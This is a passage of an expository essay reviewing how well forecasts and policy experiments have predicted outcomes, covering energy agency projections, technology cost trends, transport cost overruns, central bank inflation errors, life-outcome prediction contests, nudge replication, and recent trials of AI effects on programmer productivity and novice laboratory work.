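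EIA publishes alternative scenarios, such as high oil prices or low economic growth, but attaches no probabilities to them. Kaack and colleagues instead drew a bell curve around each new forecast, with its width set by the errors of past forecasts that looked equally far ahead. If earlier five-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 10%, for example, a new five-year forecast of 100 would have about a two-thirds chance of being within 10 units of the outcome. Ranges built this way did better than EIA's scenarios for all 18 quantities. Subtracting past bias from the forecast itself usually made it less accurate.

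EIA took up part of this advice and included standard deviations of its errors in the 2022 audit. However, its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) replaced the tables of percentage errors with charts, explanations and a larger data file, so readers now have to calculate EIA's average error themselves.

### Is a projection under current law a prediction?

EIA has always answered its critics by saying that its projections are not statements of what will happen. The 2022 audit described them as what the agency believes "would happen" under its assumptions, and the 2026 edition changed the wording to "could happen".

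The answer is partly right, because a legislator who wants to know what a bill would change needs a baseline without the bill. But a projection under current law is a conditional forecast, and its condition no longer holds if the law changes. EIA's Reference case had the tax credits for wind and solar power expiring, but Congress extended them several times, so the projections for wind and solar were too low. New laws also tended to reduce the energy used per dollar of output, which EIA overestimated in 96% of its projections.

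But this defence covers only errors caused by changes in law. The biggest surprise in American energy was shale gas. Drillers learned to dig longer horizontal wells and fracture the rock more effectively, and in some years gas production exceeded even EIA's projection that assumed unusually plentiful supply. Cheap gas displaced coal in the 2010s, years before the environmental rules that EIA blames for some of coal's later decline.

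Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the IPCC's reports, greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, made by nine teams using these models, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. At that rate, a system becomes 80% cheaper over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

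Even the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress projected solar costs that were far too high, so the assumption that policy wouldn't change can't fully explain the error. Part of it came from the models themselves, because many modellers had assumed that solar costs could never fall below a set minimum, and actual costs repeatedly did.

Readers often ignore the conditions attached to projections. Kaack and colleagues found that policy analysts often used such projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of the uncertainty. When the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its widest-ever range of scenarios in 2025, many people asked which was the most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. That is a reasonable question for someone who has to build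 a power line. An agency that doesn't want its baseline used as a best guess could publish a best guess next to it. It could also rerun its old models with the actual laws and oil prices to show how much of the error came from the models themselves.

### The IEA's flat line for solar power

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarised their university's audit of the IEA's World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 in a column for pv magazine. The audit found that the IEA had been largely accurate about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated the growth of solar power. In the IEA's most ambitious 2022 scenario, annual solar installations peaked at 657 gigawatts (GW) in 2040. The researchers put actual installations in 2024 at 593 GW, though PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* gives a lower figure.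 They advocate a fully renewable energy system, so they have a stake in the argument, but other researchers had noticed the same pattern.

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA came to underestimate solar growth. For years, the IEA projected in its central scenario that annual installations would stay at their current level. When installations rose, it moved the starting point up in the next edition and drew another flat line from there. If installations actually grow by 30% a year, the world installs 2.4 times as much over five years as the flat line implies. Resetting the line each year keeps the next year's forecast fairly close but leaves the five-year forecast just as wrong.

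The IEA in effect assumed no change, the same rule that beat the EIA's forecasts on ten quantities. Extending the existing trend would have been much more accurate for solar power. Both rules are easy to apply, but a forecaster has to know which one suits the next ten years.

The IEA has recently made more forecasts of flat annual solar installations, and such forecasts are not always wrong. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for new renewable capacity in 2025–30 by 5%, or 248 GW, mostly because of changes in the United States and China, Argus Media reported. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), it expected 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity in that period, or 600 GW a year, with almost 600 GW in 2025 alone. In November 2026 it again forecast 3.6 terawatts, this time for 2026–31. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth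 By 2035* reports that installations average about 540 GW a year in one of the IEA's long-term scenarios, which assumes no change in policy. China is by far the largest market, and its government can slow installations as well as speed them up, so the old error may not recur.

### Experts against trend lines

A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology wants to know how cheap it will become. It can ask specialists, or it can extend the trend in past costs. Trend models usually rest on one of two regularities. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

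cost = c × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, c is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls 20% each time Q doubles, b is about 0.32.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies whose 2019 costs were known. The models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six, and the models' ranges included the actual cost much more often. The experts were overconfident, which is common. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual values too often fall outside experts' ranges.

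Both experts and models still underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the comparison covered at most ten years, in a period when many governments were promoting clean energy at once, and that the researchers warn against generalising from it. A new technology may have no cost trend to extend, and experts might then be more useful if they assessed its design instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then use past technologies to turn the ratings into likely cost declines. In tests on three technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

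Way and colleagues report a much larger test of trend models, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. But trend models work only for a select group of technologies. After inflation, most technologies have cost about the same for as long as records have existed, and nuclear power has become more expensive. When they tested their method on solar power, wind power and batteries, Way and colleagues also used the amounts that people later built, which a forecaster in 2010 did not know and which the IEA got wrong.

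Governments can influence production, so a forecast that bases costs on production would help them steer technology if more production caused lower costs. The forecast's accuracy doesn't show that it does. Suppose production has doubled every two years and costs have fallen by 20% with each doubling. Costs have then fallen by about 11% a year, and both Wright's law and Moore's law fit the record perfectly. Now a subsidy makes production double every year. Wright's law implies that costs will fall by 20% a year, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling by 11%, with or without the subsidy. Way and colleagues say that the two laws were about equally accurate in past tests because technologies often grow exponentially for decades. They prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress, but they acknowledge that production does not itself cause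 costs to drop and only goes along with things that do, such as research.

A modeller who uses Wright's law still has to decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible assumptions, such as whether producers in different regions learn from each other, led to materially different projections even when the learning rate was the same.

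### Military technology thirty years ahead

Long-range forecasts of military technology proved surprisingly accurate in one audit. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare technology in 2020. The forecasts came from a news magazine, a think tank, a book, an army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. At least four of a panel of ten senior Army scientists and engineers rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, perhaps because the cost and power of computers were already following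 steady trends.

Kott and Perconti used a generous standard, counting a forecast as entirely true if the technology was on sale, in experimental use or had passed its tests in any developed country by the deadline. A study by Fye and colleagues, which required events to happen close to the predicted year, found that only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful. Kott and Perconti also removed vague forecasts, dropped the forecasters' caveats, and had no simple rule for comparison. Their list includes contradictory forecasts. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another said that such guns would not be available on the ground or in the air.

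Kott and Perconti think the more serious limitation is that they didn't count technologies that nobody forecast. An army that correctly expects robot scouts may still lose to a weapon it didn't foresee. They also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to promising fields of research in which investment continued. They think this supports using such forecasts to plan research, but the forecasts may have helped cause the continued investment, since army officers wrote some of them and armies fund much of the research.

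### Cost estimates and the people who make them

The forecasters in these audits had few obvious reasons to want a wrong forecast. Railway planners often have one, because the government is more likely to build a railway if they estimate a low cost and many passengers.

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the best-known evidence on cost and demand forecasts for transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. In a 2005 study of demand, the same researchers found that rail projects attracted on average about half the expected passengers. Road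 traffic forecasts were off by more than 20% in half the cases, but the errors went in both directions, and average traffic was about 10% higher than forecast.

They concluded that planners had often lied, because honest forecasters would make errors in both directions and learn from them over the decades. That is plausible for forecasts of rail passengers, but a consistent bias doesn't prove lying. If ten projects will each cost 100 and honest estimates range from 80 to 120, a government that builds only those with estimates below 100 will go over budget on every project it builds. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have objected that projects change after approval, so the final cost may be for a different project from the one in the estimate.

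Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference-class forecasting, does not require anyone to settle who lied. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar finished projects, such as urban railways.
2. Find out how far each went over its estimate.
3. Add enough to the new estimate to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level.

In 2004 the British government, drawing on Flyvbjerg's data, advised rail planners to add 40% to their cost estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The basic estimate for the Edinburgh tram was about £255 million, so adding 57% would have given about £400 million. The tram opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million, on a shorter line than planned. The method allows for a one-in-five chance of an overrun, so one failure doesn't refute it, but the tram shows how large such an overrun can be. The method also only predicts the cost.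 Setting aside another 57% gives a minister a more realistic budget, but builders who know about the reserve may feel less pressure to save money.

### The Bank of England

In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. It reached 9% that April and 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. The Bank could hardly have forecast the invasion, but Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* attributes the error partly to the Bank's probable faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that firms and households would go on expecting low inflation whatever happened to their energy bills. The Bank had to raise interest rates further and faster than it had signalled, and heavy criticism followed, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*.

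*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts, despite the large recent errors, were still accurate compared with common alternatives. Most other forecasters also missed the surge.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, made 12 recommendations on three themes: the data and software behind the forecast, how the forecast supports decisions on interest rates, and how the Bank explains those decisions to the public. The last two themes concern the use of forecasts, which an audit of accuracy leaves out. Bernanke found some of the main software out of date. He also wanted the Bank to publish more alternative scenarios and to drop its fan charts, which show a widening band of possible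 outcomes around the central forecast.

The Bank has adopted some of this. Its Monetary Policy Report of May 2025 included one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. From November 2025, it also published a short statement by each of the nine people who vote on interest rates, so readers could see how each interpreted the same forecast. These changes may make decisions easier to understand, though it's too early to say whether they improve the decisions themselves. Relying on scenarios also carries a risk. The Bank had based the width of its fan charts partly on its past errors, and in the American energy data, ranges built from past errors were much more reliable than scenarios without probabilities.

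### Planning the grid for data centres

Forecasts of the electricity used by data centres have been wrong in both directions. In *Forbes* in 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that it was reasonable to project that half the American grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the country's electricity, and warned that their consumption could nearly double by 2011 to more than 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Instead, growth almost stopped as companies ran several programs on each server and moved work to large, efficient sites. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and would use 73 TWh in 2020.

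That forecast turned out too low. In a 2024 report, the laboratory estimated that consumption had reached 76 TWh in 2018 and rose to 176 TWh in 2023, partly because of servers with AI chips that use a lot of power. A forecast that assumed the existing trend would continue would have been wrong both when growth stopped and when it resumed. The laboratory's new forecast for 2028 was between 325 and 580 TWh, a range wider than the total amount American data centres used in 2023.

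Grid companies have to plan construction from such forecasts now, because power lines and power stations take years to build. The IEA expects data centres to account for about half the growth in American electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 GW of that from data centres. Mytton, in *Predictions in energy and computing*, points out that building too much wastes resources, but building too little may be worse because it can delay projects or make the system fail.

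Incentives affect these numbers too. A developer may ask several utilities for power for the same data centre and build it wherever the connection comes first, so adding up the requests exaggerates demand. Many American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them little reason to question a high forecast. In July 2025 Ohio regulators let the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. AEP Ohio later reported that requests had fallen from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

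## Tests of social-science predictions and policy experiments

Forecasters of electricity demand add up the decisions of millions of people, so unexpected individual decisions partly cancel out. A child-protection agency does not have this advantage, because it has to predict what will happen in one particular family. Researchers have tested how accurate such predictions can be. They have also run thousands of experiments to measure the effects of policies and checked whether the results hold in other places and for larger numbers of people.

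### Predicting what will happen to a child

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how a group of American children and their families were doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a survey that had followed families in large cities since the birth of a child around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the teams had 12,942 variables from the child's first nine years, such as the parents' income, the child's test scores and what teachers thought of the child. The organisers also gave the teams the age-15 results for half the families and kept back the rest to score the predictions.

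The six outcomes to predict were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or had struggled to pay for basic needs, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers scored the models by their held-out R². "Held-out" means that they used only families whose results the teams had never seen. A flexible model can fit the families it already has almost perfectly, just by memorising them, and still be useless for anyone else. R² compares the model's errors with those of a person who knows nothing about any child and always guesses the average:

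R² = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for trouble paying for basic needs, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a best score of only 0.03 for losing a job. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be with no information about the child. With a score of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

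The thousands of variables added little accuracy. The organisers compared the teams' models with a simple one that used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. The simple model did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many of the teams. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The models were reasonably accurate for families who kept their homes but badly wrong for those who lost them, who are the families a housing agency would want to find.

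Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six outcomes that were hard to predict. They fitted up to 15,160 models to each of 484 outcomes from the same survey. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate models were usually little better than a very simple procedure. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half the families and plan to repeat the test on the rest.

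By 2020 social scientists had published more than 750 articles based on this survey, so Salganik and colleagues ask how researchers can understand these families so well and predict so little. One possible answer is that researchers mostly know about averages. For example, children whose mothers went to college may get better grades on average, but their grades still vary enormously.

### Chance, missing information and too much information

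Sara McLanahan, one of the survey's leaders, thought the result meant either that luck "plays a major role in people's lives" or that theories were missing important variables, Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, reported. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many of them with children whose grades had been far from the best model's prediction. They divide the error of any such model into two parts:

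average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. A better method can reduce learning error, but reducing irreducible error requires different data.

Some of the missing information concerned events that happened after the survey stopped collecting data, when the children were nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy, stable childhood until her father died. Her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 out of 4, compared with the model's prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered when his mother made him work upstairs again.

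In other cases the information existed but nobody had asked for it. Lola did much better than predicted, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. A survey could ask about helpful neighbours, but each extra question makes it harder to learn patterns from the data, because fewer people share any given combination of answers. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations would far outnumber the people who have ever lived.

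*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Births there should be comparatively easy to predict, because most are planned and the country keeps detailed records on its whole population. The best model based on official registers, which covered about six million people, identified 64% of those who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked had one. The best model based on a survey of 1,382 people identified 66%, and 91% of its picks were correct.

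The contest used the F1 score, which combines these two percentages and equals 1 for a perfect model. The register model scored 0.59 and the survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the scores hard to compare, but the register model was also less accurate when the researchers tested both models on the same people. A model that used only survey answers about whether and when people wanted children scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey models in the contest.

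Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score for predictions from the survey. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck determined how long couples took to conceive, whether a pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many unplanned births they attributed to failed contraception. Biological luck therefore explains some, but not all, of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. More data of the same kind would probably not close the rest of the gap, since the register model hardly improved once it was trained on about 100,000 people.

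### Limits set by the system itself

Luck can matter even more when people copy one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many people would pass on a Twitter post containing a link. They had 852 million posts from one month and data on the author, the topic, and the past success of both the author and the link. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. A model using only the author's past success did almost as well, so they doubted more variables would help much.

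They then simulated a network of seven million users in which they knew everything about each post except how chance would affect its spread. They started a post a thousand times from the same user, with the same probability of being passed on, and measured how much the results varied. When all posts were equally contagious, perfect knowledge gave an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, probably because a few highly contagious posts can either spread widely or die out early. Small errors in estimating contagiousness reduced it further. A more realistic network could have different limits, but these results show that a model can be far from perfectly accurate even when nothing is wrong with it.

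Averages were much easier to predict than individual outcomes. In an earlier study of Twitter that Martin and colleagues cite, a model explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts, but its average predictions matched the average results almost exactly. A regulator who cares about the total number of accidents can do well with a model that predicts poorly which firms will have them.

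Martin and colleagues also warn against the common practice of getting high prediction scores by waiting until something has started to spread. A film that sells many tickets on its first weekend will probably do well overall. That forecast can help a cinema schedule showings, but it comes too late to help the director make a better film.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists predict national averages. 86 teams received more than three years of past data and forecast up to 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias, for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple rules, based on the historical average, random changes like those in the past, and a straight line.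 The teams were significantly more accurate than all three rules for only one trend, and significantly more accurate than 802 members of the public for four.

The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, when the past was an unusually poor guide. Six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with more recent data and beat all three rules for five trends, though a straight line predicted polarisation much better. Teams did better if they had scientific expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second. Superforecasters keep their lead from year to year far more often, so much of the success in this contest may have been luck.

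### Measuring an effect without predicting anybody's future

An experiment can measure an instrument effect, or how much a policy changes an outcome, even if nobody can predict what will happen to a single person. Suppose a school authority randomly assigns tutors to 1,000 of 2,000 pupils. The pupils' grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, mostly for reasons nobody can foresee, and a tutor raises grades by 0.1 points. Influences such as deaths in the family and video games at home will be about equally common in both groups, so their effects nearly cancel out. The difference between the groups' average grades will have a standard error of about 0.03 points, which is small enough to detect the effect. Yet tutoring would explain less than 1% of the variation in grades.

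Low scores in prediction contests are therefore no reason to think that social policies don't work. Experiments also avoid the mistake of treating a predictor as a cause. In the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, published in 2019, economists randomly chose about 3,300 of almost 5,000 university employees and offered them a health programme. Those who joined had lower medical bills than those who didn't, because healthier employees were more likely to join. The employees who were offered the programme spent about as much on medical care as those who weren't.

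### Published effects and real effects

The evidence on nudges is unusually good for checking whether published effects are typical. Nudges are small changes in how people receive information or choices, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, and many governments have set up "nudge units" to test them. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 trials from academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American nudge units. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

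DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Suppose a letter raises tax payments by 1.4 points, and researchers test it in many small trials with a standard error of 3 points. An estimate must be at least 5.9 points to be statistically significant in the expected direction. About 7% of the trials will reach that threshold. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be 7.2 points, and readers will think the letter is about five times as effective as it is, even if all the researchers are honest.

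In an earlier version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but people who worked in nudge units were close. They had seen failures that other readers of the journals had not.

Researchers can detect some of these exaggerated effects by repeating studies. In 2018 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them produced a significant effect in the same direction. Across all 21, the effects averaged about half their original size. The largest recent effort is SCORE, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded. Its researchers repeated studies from 164 social and behavioural science papers and reported in 2026 that about half the papers had replicated. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies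 to 0.10 in the repetitions.

These results don't mean that half of all social science is false. A repetition can fail because its sample was too small or its conditions were different. The original studies had also all reported positive findings, which are the ones most likely to be exaggerated. An official who has only one published study should still expect a smaller effect than the study reports.

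### From one place to another

A real effect in one place may be absent in another. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt collected results from 635 papers on 20 types of programme in developing countries, such as cash payments to poor families and treatment for intestinal worms. She tested how well a set of results would predict the result of another study of the same type of programme and the same outcome. For the median combination of programme and outcome, the prediction had the right sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she allowed for sample size.

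Some findings depend less on the setting. In the Many Labs 2 project, psychologists repeated 28 experiments with people from 36 countries and territories. Only about half the effects appeared again, usually in most places, while the rest usually failed everywhere. Most of the experiments were short tasks that people could do at a computer. A school programme also depends on teachers, parents, budgets and transport, which vary much more between countries than on-screen instructions do.

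Timing can change an effect too. In early 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines had just become available, the University of California, Los Angeles sent its patients text messages inviting them to book an appointment. Hengchen Dai and her colleagues found that the messages raised the vaccination rate by 3.6 percentage points. Telling patients that the vaccine had "just been made available" to them made the messages more effective. A few months later, another team tried similar messages on people in Rhode Island who were still unvaccinated and detected no effect. By then, most people who only needed a reminder had probably already gotten vaccinated.

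Experts can also fail to predict which instrument will suit a new setting. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and her colleagues published a "megastudy" in which 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get people to exercise. They tested them all at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best gave members a few extra points, worth about nine cents, for coming back after a missed workout. Public-health professors, professionals who apply behavioural science and members of the public all failed to predict which programmes would work best.

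The winning programme's lead was probably also exaggerated, because the best of 54 results is usually partly due to luck. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, which matters more to a health ministry than which programme came first.

Experts have done much better in other experiments. DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, and the average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Some of those incentives were different rates of pay, and it is easy to predict that people type more when they earn more. The gym programmes, by contrast, were all plausible ideas from specialists and had fairly similar effects. An official's choice between plausible versions of a rule is probably more like the gym case.

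### From a trial to a whole country

A programme's results may also change when a government takes it over. In Kenya, researchers tested a plan to hire extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores rose significantly when an international charity hired the teachers, but did not rise when the government offered identical contracts. Tessa Bold and her colleagues (2018) attribute the difference mainly to delays and political opposition. The teachers' union fought the government's scheme but not the charity's small programme, and many teachers came to expect permanent jobs from the government.

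Large programmes can also change wages, prices and the supply of workers. In Tennessee in the late 1980s, an experiment with about 11,600 pupils found that young children learned more in smaller classes. In 1996, California began paying schools across the state to shrink classes. Schools had to hire thousands of teachers at once, many of them inexperienced or without full qualifications, and this offset some of the benefit. The Tennessee researchers couldn't have measured that problem, because a few dozen schools can hire more teachers without running out of good ones.

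A carefully designed experiment can measure some of these reactions. In France, Bruno Crépon and his colleagues studied job counselling for unemployed graduates in 235 local areas. They randomly varied the share of job seekers who were offered counselling, from none in some areas to all in others. Counselled job seekers were more likely to find stable work than others in the same area. But some of this gain came at the expense of job seekers without counselling, who did worse than similar people in areas with no programme. A trial in a single town would have counted the harm to uncounselled job seekers as a benefit of counselling.

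For a measured effect to transfer, four things have to stay constant, or the researchers must know how to adjust for a change:

1. **The instrument.** The new organisation has to deliver the same thing, at the same quality.
2. **The people.** They have to respond in the same way, or the researchers have to know which kinds of people respond and how many of each there are.
3. **The alternative.** People who don't get the programme must be left with the same options as in the trial. A free tutor helps less if everyone already has one.
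4. **The surroundings.** Wages, supplies, politics and competitors must not react differently because the programme is larger.

Researchers can adjust for a different mix of people if they have measured the right traits:

effect in the new place = sum of (share of each group × effect in that group)

Suppose a reminder raises clinic attendance by 10 percentage points among forgetful patients and does nothing for those who can't get time off work. It would raise attendance by 6 points in a town where 60% of patients are forgetful, but by only 2 points in a town where 20% are. A larger trial in the first town would measure the 6-point effect more precisely, but wouldn't make it more relevant to the second. Counting the forgetful patients in the second town would help, and would probably cost less than a new trial.

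Small tested changes to public services meet these conditions fairly often. When a tax office tests a letter on 50,000 people and then sends it to a million, it uses the same printer and wording, and the people are similar. An effect of 1.4 percentage points would then mean that 14,000 more people paid on time, at almost no extra cost. The nudge units' modest average effect is therefore good news for the agencies, which would have struggled to detect it without experiments. Yet when DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, they found that the cities had adopted the nudge in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption, which depended most on whether the city already sent out the letter or message that the trial had modified.

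Advanced AI is a much harder case for policy experiments, because companies replace the product within months and users change their habits around it.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the results of an experiment by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large, established open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

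| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimate by the programmers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took two hours without AI thus took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the programmers believed they had finished in 1 hour 36 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% more time, but even 2% more time is far from what anyone expected. Because the programmers misjudged how long their own work took, people's answers to surveys about how much time AI saves them may also be wrong.

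The slowdown was never a good estimate of AI's effect on programmers in general, as METR said. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) discusses it alongside studies that found gains, and mentions the time programmers spent checking and correcting the AI's suggestions as a reason for the delay. In one of the studies that found gains, people wrote a small web server from scratch and finished about 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Someone starting a new program doesn't have to avoid breaking a million lines of existing code. The people and tasks were so different that both results could be right.

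METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer models, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that the ten programmers who had returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered these results unreliable, and thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from joining. It decided to redesign the experiment.

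By October 2026, few programmers would still have chosen the models behind the original result, and the LEAP panel had seen how quickly AI was becoming able to complete longer programming tasks. Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is therefore a mistake. The study's finding about self-assessment may hold for longer because it is about people, though programmers could have become better judges with practice.

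Companies now also have automatic records of how programmers work, which are easier to collect than experimental data. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells such measurements. By May 2026, individual programmers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes at the companies may have contributed. Unlike METR's experiment, the records include the time colleagues spend checking the code.

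### Novices in a biology laboratory

Whether AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus is an important question for AI safety rules. Much of the evidence comes from written tests, on which leading models have beaten experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of novices using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet and the leading models of the time, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other could use only the internet.

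Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded.

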